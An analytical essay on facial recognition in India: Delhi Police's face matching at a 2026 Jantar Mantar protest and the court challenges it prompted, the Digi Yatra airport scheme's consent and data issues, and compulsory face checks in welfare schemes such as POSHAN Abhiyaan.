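On 20 June 2026 the Cockroach Janta Party (CJP) and several student groups began a sit-in at Jantar Mantar, a protest site in central Delhi, over the leak of the exam paper for NEET, the national entrance test for medical colleges. A month later they tried to march on Parliament. Delhi Police said more than 30,000 protesters were present that day (Jain, 2026, *No Excessive Force Used Against Student Protesters, Parliament March Was Illegal*). The CJP ended the protest on 25 July, after the education minister resigned.

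According to Rahim, an opposition member of Parliament, the police put four facial recognition units at key entrances and exits to the site, and filmed from drones, a surveillance tower and their own mobile phones. He says a vehicle called Ikshana analysed live video. SFLC.in says it had eight cameras with an all-round view. Some officers wore smart glasses, but accounts differ on the make. The News Minute identifies the glasses in pictures from the site as Meta's, while Rahim cites purchase records for AjnaLens glasses, which have facial recognition. The make matters because glasses that only record video do not identify anyone until somebody runs the footage through other software.

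SFLC.in responded on 29 July, four days after the protest ended. It based its statement on press reports and social media images rather than its own investigation, and mostly discloses this. The statement calls on the Government of India to halt surveillance technologies that "disproportionately impact" privacy and free speech. It does not make clear whether SFLC.in wants to stop all the equipment it lists or only the equipment that has this impact. The list includes body-worn cameras, which can also record police misconduct, and crowd-density software, which need not identify anyone. A demand to stop matching protesters' faces would have been clearer and harder to refuse.

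The statement also says that the Government of NCT of Delhi, the city's elected government, had reportedly deployed the technology. This names the wrong government, because the Constitution gives Delhi's legislature no power over policing, and Delhi Police works under the Union home ministry, as Rahim's petition notes. SFLC.in correctly addressed its demand to the central government, which alone can order Delhi Police to stop using the technology.

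SFLC.in's own lawsuit from the protests challenged internet shutdowns rather than facial recognition. It asked the Delhi High Court to quash six home ministry orders suspending mobile internet within 1.5 kilometres of Jantar Mantar. SFLC.in argued that the orders repeated the statutory words "public safety" and "public emergency" without giving reasons, and that an under-secretary had signed them instead of the competent authority. SFLC.in withdrew the case after the protest ended, as Bar and Bench's *PIL challenging internet shutdown around Jantar Mantar withdrawn from Delhi High Court* reported. It had also asked the court to require publication of all future suspension orders, which would have been just as useful after the protest.

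### Filming and matching in the Delhi High Court

Aishe Ghosh, a former president of the Jawaharlal Nehru University Students' Union, brought the High Court case against the surveillance. She wanted the police to stop mass filming at Jantar Mantar unless there was an imminent threat to public order, and to destroy the personal data they had collected. The government's lawyer, Solicitor General Tushar Mehta, replied that the police always film protests there and do so for law and order, not "snooping", according to Deccan Chronicle's *Jantar Mantar Protest Videography Wasn't for Snooping, SG Tells Delhi HC* (2026). He also said it was ironic that people posting hundreds of videos of themselves complained about privacy. Bar and Bench's *Right to privacy claims at protest site ironic* reports that Ghosh's lawyer, Nandita Rao, answered that filming by the state is different from filming by protesters.

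Rao is right about the difference, since a protester with a phone can't look up the people around her in a police database. But Mehta's point shows a weakness in Ghosh's demand. Even if the police stopped filming, they could download the protesters' own videos and search for the faces in them. An effective rule would have to restrict face matching as well as filming.

After the protest, the government told the court that the case no longer served a purpose. Ghosh's lawyers replied that the images still existed, so the request to destroy them still stood. The judges were unpersuaded. They wanted to "let things cool down" and suggested a more general petition that could ask for guidelines, according to ThePrint's *PIL over surveillance at Jantar Mantar protest infructuous, Centre tells Delhi HC* (2026). On 28 July they again suggested a fresh petition, this time after a study of police procedures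 and the DPDP Act, Prasad (2026) reported in *Jantar Mantar Protests*. A general petition is better suited to seeking guidelines, but it does little for people whose images the police already hold. It is unclear what final order the judges made.

### The Supreme Court petition

Rahim filed his petition in the Supreme Court the same day, through the lawyer who had filed Ghosh's. His petition is broader than hers and directly challenges the matching of faces. Rahim asks the court to stop facial recognition at peaceful assemblies until Parliament passes a law authorising it or, failing that, to require an impact assessment before each use. He also wants the police to disclose their databases and match thresholds, and to let people find out whether the system recorded them and apply for deletion. The respondents include the two companies that supplied the vehicle and the AjnaLens glasses. Rahim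 says no agreement on how they handle the data is public, a concern SFLC.in also raised in its study.

On 13 August the court issued notice to the central government and the police commissioner, according to Hindustan Times' *SC to test legality of Delhi Police use of facial recognition* (2026). The court also attached the case to earlier petitions on the issue, according to The Pioneer's *SC to hear plea against Delhi Police's facial recognition use at protest* (2026).

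The police filed their answer within a week. Roy, in *Facial recognition tech used at CJP protests*, reported that they claimed to have identified 2,873 people with criminal records at the site between 20 and 26 July, 92 of them linked to more than ten cases each. The police denied indiscriminate surveillance, saying the system does not capture or keep profiles of everyone present. But the software must analyse other people's faces to find those it identifies in a crowd, so this can only be true of what the system keeps.

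The police also described the people in the database sometimes as having criminal records and sometimes as accused of serious offences, though an accused person may later be acquitted. SFLC.in had criticised this loose use of "criminal" three years earlier. Here it determines who can be identified at a protest, even though a criminal record does not take away the right to attend one.

The 2,873 matches equal nearly a tenth of the largest crowd the police reported, although many more people may have passed through during the week. How many matches were correct depends partly on the size of the database, which is disputed. Suppose the software confuses two strangers once in every ten million comparisons. In a crowd of 30,000, it would produce about 60 false matches against a database of 20,000 faces and about 1,000 against one of 350,000. This error rate is hypothetical, and officers may have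 removed false matches before arriving at their total. To assess that total, the court would need to know how many alerts officers rejected and how they confirmed the rest.

The police rely on statutes that let them hold the biometrics of people accused of crimes. Rahim replies that the Criminal Procedure (Identification) Act, 2022 covers people who have been convicted, arrested or detained, or whom a court has ordered to give security for good behaviour, and not people at a lawful assembly. Both can be right, because a power to keep an arrested man's photograph in a database does not obviously include a power to scan thousands of other people and check them against it. For the scanning, the police have little more than their internal order of June 2022, which is a weak basis because the Puttaswamy test requires a law.

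The police have a better argument on proportionality. In *Malak Singh v. State of Punjab and Haryana* (December 1980), the Supreme Court accepted discreet surveillance of habitual offenders, and the police can say they were looking only for people with serious cases against them. Rahim answers that the same judgment requires grounds for suspecting each person watched, and that barricades, entry checks and ordinary cameras would have protected the site. His case is stronger still if the police keep the footage. He cites a press report in which a senior officer said the police were following no retention guidelines during the protests and the footage could stay on their systems indefinitely.

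It is unclear whether the Supreme Court has taken any further step since the hearing on 18 August. Delhi Police has meanwhile continued to expand its equipment. *Delhi police riot vans, facial recognition cameras raise surveillance questions* (McConvey, 2026) reports that in October the force was planning riot vans with AI and a network of facial recognition cameras.

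## Face checks at airports and in welfare schemes

Digi Yatra, which lets air passengers in India pass airport checkpoints by face verification, is officially voluntary, unlike Delhi Police's scanning of protesters' faces. SFLC.in has asked the government to keep it voluntary, while IFF wants it withdrawn. Welfare schemes increasingly use similar checks, and people who refuse them may lose food or money.

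Digi Yatra went live in December 2022. By 30 May 2026 it operated at 38 airports, and passengers had used it for more than 100 million journeys, according to IANS's *Digi Yatra enables over 10 crore journeys at 38 airports*. People had downloaded the app more than 24 million times, and the government planned to add 27 airports by 2027. Hindustan Times' *Digi Yatra trials for international flyers begin at 7 airports* (2026) reported in November that trials for international passengers were under way and a full launch was due in 2027.

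### From the phone to the boarding gate

The Digi Yatra Foundation's *Digi Yatra Privacy Policy* (2024) describes a process with five steps:

1. The passenger logs in with a mobile number and a one-time code, then provides an Aadhaar number and takes a selfie. Software compares the selfie with the Aadhaar photograph.
2. If they match, the app saves a digital credential containing the selfie on the phone. The system deletes the Aadhaar photograph.
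3. Before each trip, the passenger uploads a boarding pass and agrees to send it, with the credential, to the departure airport.
4. Cameras at the airport's checkpoints compare the passenger's face with the image in the credential.
5. The airport deletes the data within 24 hours of the flight's departure. The credential stays on the phone until the passenger deletes it or removes the app.

Under the policy, passengers can use their face "and / or" their boarding pass at the checkpoints. With a boarding pass, the gate can compare one face with one credential. A gate that relied on the face alone would have to search every image passengers had shared for that day's flights, which is identification on a small scale.

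In the Ministry of Civil Aviation's *Digi Yatra FRT Data* (2024), the minister told Parliament that the Foundation stores no personal information about users. The Foundation's own policy contradicts this. Its central system keeps the user's mobile number until they log out, and boarding pass data for 14 days as a transaction log. A boarding pass barcode normally contains the passenger's name, booking reference and flight, so the Foundation holds a two-week record of who was booked to fly where, even if it has no central collection of faces.

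### Who owns the Foundation

The Foundation is a non-profit company. The Airports Authority of India, a state body, owns 26 per cent, and the companies that run the Bengaluru, Delhi, Hyderabad, Mumbai and Cochin airports own the other 74 per cent. The ministry says the RTI Act does not cover the Foundation because it is a company of this type. It gave Parliament this answer in *Digi Yatra Central Ecosystem* (2024). According to The Wire, the ministry had earlier told the technology news site MediaNama much the same in reply to an RTI request.

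The ministry's reasoning is incomplete, because the RTI Act covers bodies that the government owns, controls or substantially finances, which can include a non-profit company. The government has a good argument that it neither owns nor substantially finances the Foundation, since the Airports Authority holds a minority stake and the airport operators pay for the scheme. Whether the government controls the Foundation is more debatable, because the Foundation exists to carry out a ministry policy. An applicant could also avoid the dispute by asking the Airports Authority, which the Act covers, for the records it holds as a shareholder.

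### Forced and unknowing enrolment

In January 2024, passengers complained that airport staff were forcing them to enrol or capturing their faces without consent. At the time, passengers without the app could enrol at an airport kiosk for a single journey. The Foundation's chief executive, Suresh Khadakbhavi, told MIT Sloan Management Review for its article *What India’s DigiYatra Reveals About the Architecture of Frictionless Travel* that kiosk users had to click through consent forms. Some passengers later said they had not understood what they were joining.

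A survey by the community platform LocalCircles suggests that this was common. Disha Verma of IFF reports in The India Forum's *Digi Yatra* (2024) that 29 per cent of 21,000 domestic passengers flying from Delhi had signed up without realising it. Accounts of another result differ. Verma says that only 15 per cent used the service knowing its benefits, whereas Biometric Update's *Digi Yatra still ruffling feathers among air travelers, but keeps growing* says that 15 per cent enrolled because they could not find the ordinary gate. The second version would be direct evidence of pressure. LocalCircles respondents may not be typical passengers, so the exact shares are uncertain.

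Jyotiraditya Scindia, then the minister, responded on 24 January in a letter to Saket Gokhale, an opposition member of Parliament who had passed on complaints. Scindia said kiosks needed a passenger's consent before capturing a face, and that he had advised airports to train the staff who help with enrolment, according to The News Minute's *Digi Yatra at airport is voluntary process says Aviation Minister Scindia*. The next month, Digi Yatra use fell by 22 per cent at Delhi and rose by 9 per cent at Bengaluru, according to monthly figures in the ministry's *Implementation of Digi Yatra Programme* (2025). Delhi's staff may have stopped enrolling people who did not want to join, but the figures do not show why use fell.

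Passengers who know they can refuse Digi Yatra may still find it inconvenient to do so. Sukriti (2024), in *Digi Yatra and the Defect in the Idea of ‘Consent’*, described asking for the ordinary entrance at Bengaluru airport and learning that only the last gate was available, where staff still had to open a separate space.

SFLC.in (2024) raised both problems in letters dated 18 July to the civil aviation ministry and the aviation regulator, the Directorate General of Civil Aviation. It alleged that airports had been enrolling passengers by force or without their knowledge since January, and that those who opted out faced difficulties and too few ordinary gates. It said that telling passengers the law requires enrolment was misleading and illegal. SFLC.in asked both bodies to examine enrolment practices across the country and ensure airports kept the scheme voluntary.

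No direct reply to SFLC.in appears to be public. Eleven days later the ministry answered a parliamentary question from Gokhale about whether it had received complaints and what it had done about them. In *Enrollment of Passengers for DigiYatra* (2024), it acknowledged only "some media reports" and said that it had publicised the scheme as voluntary and told airport operators about the reports. This was evasive, since Gokhale himself had taken complaints to the minister in January. In November another member asked which airlines and airports passengers had complained about. The ministry's answer, *Usage of Digi Yatra* (2024), named none but confirmed that passengers could still use the manual process.

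### Who obtained the "voluntary" reply

In its July statement, SFLC.in also relied on an RTI reply in which the ministry said Digi Yatra was voluntary. SFLC.in did not say in the statement who had filed the request, but later credited "a RTI filed by SFLC" in a post on its Digital Defenders Network site.

The reply that can be traced went to IFF. Verma quotes it in The India Forum as the ministry's response to requests that IFF filed in August 2023: "Digi Yatra is not mandatory." The file that IFF published is dated 23 August 2023. In its leaflet *Know Your Rights DigiYatra Edition*, IFF advises passengers to show the reply to security staff who insist on a face scan. SFLC.in may have filed a similar request, but it does not appear to have published a reply, so IFF should get the credit.

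The reply was useful because a passenger could show it to a guard at the gate, but the ministry's position was already public. BOOM (2023) had published a ministry statement that month calling kiosk registration "completely optional".

### Consent, storage and audits

The government defends Digi Yatra on the grounds that passengers choose to use it, keep their own data and get through the airport faster. Khadakbhavi says it is not surveillance because people come to the checkpoint voluntarily, and argues that without a central database "there is nothing to hack". The government says the average time to enter an airport has fallen from 15 seconds to five. That saves each passenger only ten seconds, but lets one gate admit 720 people an hour instead of 240.

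Keeping credentials on phones reduces the damage from a single breach, but the departure airport still receives a copy. Verma found that the ministry's boarding policy allowed airports to keep travel data and the credential for 30 days, whereas the ministry told Parliament that airports delete the data 24 hours after departure, under guidelines from April 2022. The shorter period may have replaced the longer one, in which case the ministry should correct the policy.

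Government access to passenger data is a separate concern. Sukriti quotes a clause in the 2021 policy that lets any security or other government agency see the data under the protocols in force at the time. In December 2024 the ministry denied reports that tax authorities were receiving the data (Mukherjee, 2024, *Is Digi Yatra data shared with I-T dept to catch tax evaders?*), but the denial did not change the clause.

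There is also a dispute over what data the scheme's original developer, Data Evolve, holds. In March 2024 the Delhi High Court temporarily barred the company from using or transferring Digi Yatra passenger data and ordered it to hand over access to the system. The order casts some doubt on the claim that all the data were on passengers' phones, though it does not prove that Data Evolve had stored facial data.

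Audits could settle some of these doubts. The Foundation says it carries out one full audit and two smaller ones each year, and the ministry says auditors approved by CERT-In, the government's cybersecurity agency, check the system. The audit reports are not public, and CERT-In is exempt from the RTI Act. Publishing a summary of each audit, without details that would help an attacker, would answer critics better than further assurances.

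Verma argues that Digi Yatra fails every part of the Puttaswamy test, beginning with the need for a law. She is right that no statute governs the scheme, but part of it has a legal basis. A notification by the Ministry of Civil Aviation (2023), made under the Aadhaar Act, allows the Foundation to use Aadhaar to check passengers' identities if they agree. The notification also covers "Public places, Travel, Tourism and Hospitality sectors", so the credential could spread to hotels and other venues that check identity. That would make it harder to avoid, even if each venue calls it optional.

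A white paper linked to NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank, makes more modest recommendations. It says any move to make the scheme compulsory must satisfy the principles of the Puttaswamy judgment, according to Biometric Update's *Digi Yatra needs more individual control over data privacy, NITI Aayog argues*. It also recommends that passengers opt in separately before the scheme shares their data with businesses such as taxi companies. From May 2027, the DPDP Act will make the Foundation responsible for obtaining proper consent.

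### When the face check is for food

Airports can operate without face verification. When about 40 Digi Yatra workers at Surat airport went on strike over unpaid salaries in late November 2025, the face gates closed and staff checked passengers by hand. Families that depend on monthly rations need a similar fallback, but SFLC.in's Digital Defenders Network post argues that welfare schemes do not provide one.

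The post discusses three schemes. PM-Kisan pays eligible farmers 6,000 rupees a year, and since 2023 they have been able to confirm their identity with a face scan in its app. In July 2025 the central government made a previously optional face check compulsory for women collecting take-home rations from POSHAN Abhiyaan, a nutrition programme for children, pregnant women and new mothers. That month Himachal Pradesh introduced Aadhaar face checks at the shops that sell subsidised food.

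By SFLC.in's own account, farmers in PM-Kisan can use a one-time code or another biometric, such as a fingerprint, instead of a face scan, which contradicts its claim that beneficiaries have no real choice. For a farmer whose fingerprints have worn away, the scan may be the easiest option. Himachal Pradesh said it made its change because codes sent by text message did not arrive and other biometrics failed to match. Face checks could therefore mean that fewer people are wrongly refused food, provided the older methods remain available when a face fails to match.

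The POSHAN rule is harder to defend. A woman late in pregnancy may have to travel to collect food that a relative or neighbour could have brought her, and the check may then fail because the connection is poor. An airline passenger whose check fails joins another queue. If software wrongly rejected 1 per cent of genuine recipients, a scheme checking a million of them a month would turn away 10,000 unless staff could identify them in another way. A low match threshold makes sense here because denying a hungry family its ration does more harm than letting someone steal one.

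SFLC.in says neither POSHAN nor the Himachal Pradesh scheme makes provision for people whose verification fails. This overlooks national rules on subsidised grain. In October 2017 the central food ministry told states not to deny people grain when biometric authentication fails, including because of poor connectivity. Aadhaar's regulations also require organisations that use its authentication to have backup methods. These rules help only if the shopkeeper follows them and the customer knows about them. It is unclear whether POSHAN has an equivalent exception.

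The post's evidence of bias is less relevant to these checks. In one example, Amazon's software wrongly matched 28 members of the US Congress with photographs of people who had been arrested. That was a false match in a search of many faces, whereas the danger at a ration shop is that the software fails to recognise the right person. Another concerns software that guesses gender. Failure rates from the Indian schemes, broken down by age, sex and district, would be much better evidence, and SFLC.in could request them under the RTI Act.

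### The Aadhaar judgment and Pragya Prasun

SFLC.in's main legal claim is that compulsory face checks violate free and informed consent. It supports this with American biometric privacy laws, but the Illinois law it relies on most does not apply to state or local government agencies. In India, Section 7 of the Aadhaar Act allows the state to make identification a condition of welfare benefits paid from public funds, and the Supreme Court upheld that section in 2018.

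The post presents two passages from the 2018 judgment as the court's findings. According to the first, requiring Aadhaar authentication for a benefit, with no alternative, violates informational privacy. This passage appears to be the majority's summary of the petitioners' argument. The majority rejected that argument when it upheld section 7. Justice Chandrachud, the lone dissenter, would have struck down the whole Act, and he objected to making people's entitlements depend on fallible technology. His opinion is closer to SFLC.in's position but does not bind other courts.

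The second passage, which recommends rules for establishing identity by other means, does come from the majority. It concerns people whose fingerprints or irises can no longer be used to identify them because of age, injury or disability. Just before it, the judges said that nobody entitled to a benefit should lose it for such reasons. That statement is more useful to SFLC.in than the passage it quotes. The majority also said that no child should be denied a benefit for lack of an Aadhaar number. The judgment therefore supports a woman whose face the software fails to recognise, but gives little support to one who only objects to the scan.

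SFLC.in also objects that officials introduced the checks through circulars rather than legislation. Himachal Pradesh can rely on section 7 because its system uses Aadhaar. The legal basis for POSHAN is less certain if its app compares faces itself instead of using Aadhaar for each collection. A court would then have to decide whether the section 7 power to require Aadhaar authentication also covers a separate government face system.

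*Pragya Prasun v. Union of India*, decided in April 2025, strengthens the case for alternatives to face checks. The petitioners included acid attack survivors and a blind man who could not complete digital identity checks, some of which required them to blink at a camera. The Supreme Court held that the right to life includes digital access. It ordered regulators to provide other ways to show that a live person is present and to keep paper-based identity checks available.

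The case was mainly about people with disabilities using services such as banking, and the court did not decide whether the state may require a face match for food. But its reasoning explicitly covers welfare, and the court noted that poor connectivity and limited digital skills can exclude rural people. A challenge to the POSHAN rule would be strongest if the petitioner had failed the face check and not received her ration.
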